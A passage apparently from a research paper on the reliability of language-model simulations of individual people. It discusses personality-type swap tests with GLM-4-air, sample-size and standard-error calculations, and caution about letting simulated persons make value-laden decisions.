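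Claims about single types, such as how INFJs and INFPs would react to a policy, have almost no support. GLM-4-air was no better than chance at choosing a type within the right role, and in the swap test even the type itself hardly affected accuracy. A researcher who wants to make such a claim should first run a swap test on people who have taken a personality test, simulating each person once with their tested type and once with another type from the same role. If the tested type doesn't make the answers more accurate, any differences between the simulated types come from the model.

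This check does not need much data. Suppose that 100 people answer 100 questions each, and that swapping the type changes whether the simulation is right on 10% of the answers. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then √(0.10 / 10,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. The true standard error would be somewhat higher because one person's answers are related, but a gain of two points would still be easy to see. Liu and colleagues' version had ten times as many answers but no tested types.

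Among claims about one person, those about decisions have the weakest support. At a minimum, a simulation should do better than always guessing the most common answer, tested on questions that the person has already answered and the model has not seen. Su and colleagues' interviews failed this check.

A simulation that passes on average may still be wrong about a given person, and such errors are hard to detect. On 25 questions, an accuracy of 40% has a standard error of about 10 points, so one person's answers are too few to tell a useful simulation from a useless one. Reducing the error to 2 points would take about 600 answers from that person. Su and colleagues therefore advise against letting a simulated person make decisions that involve someone's values without asking the real person first.
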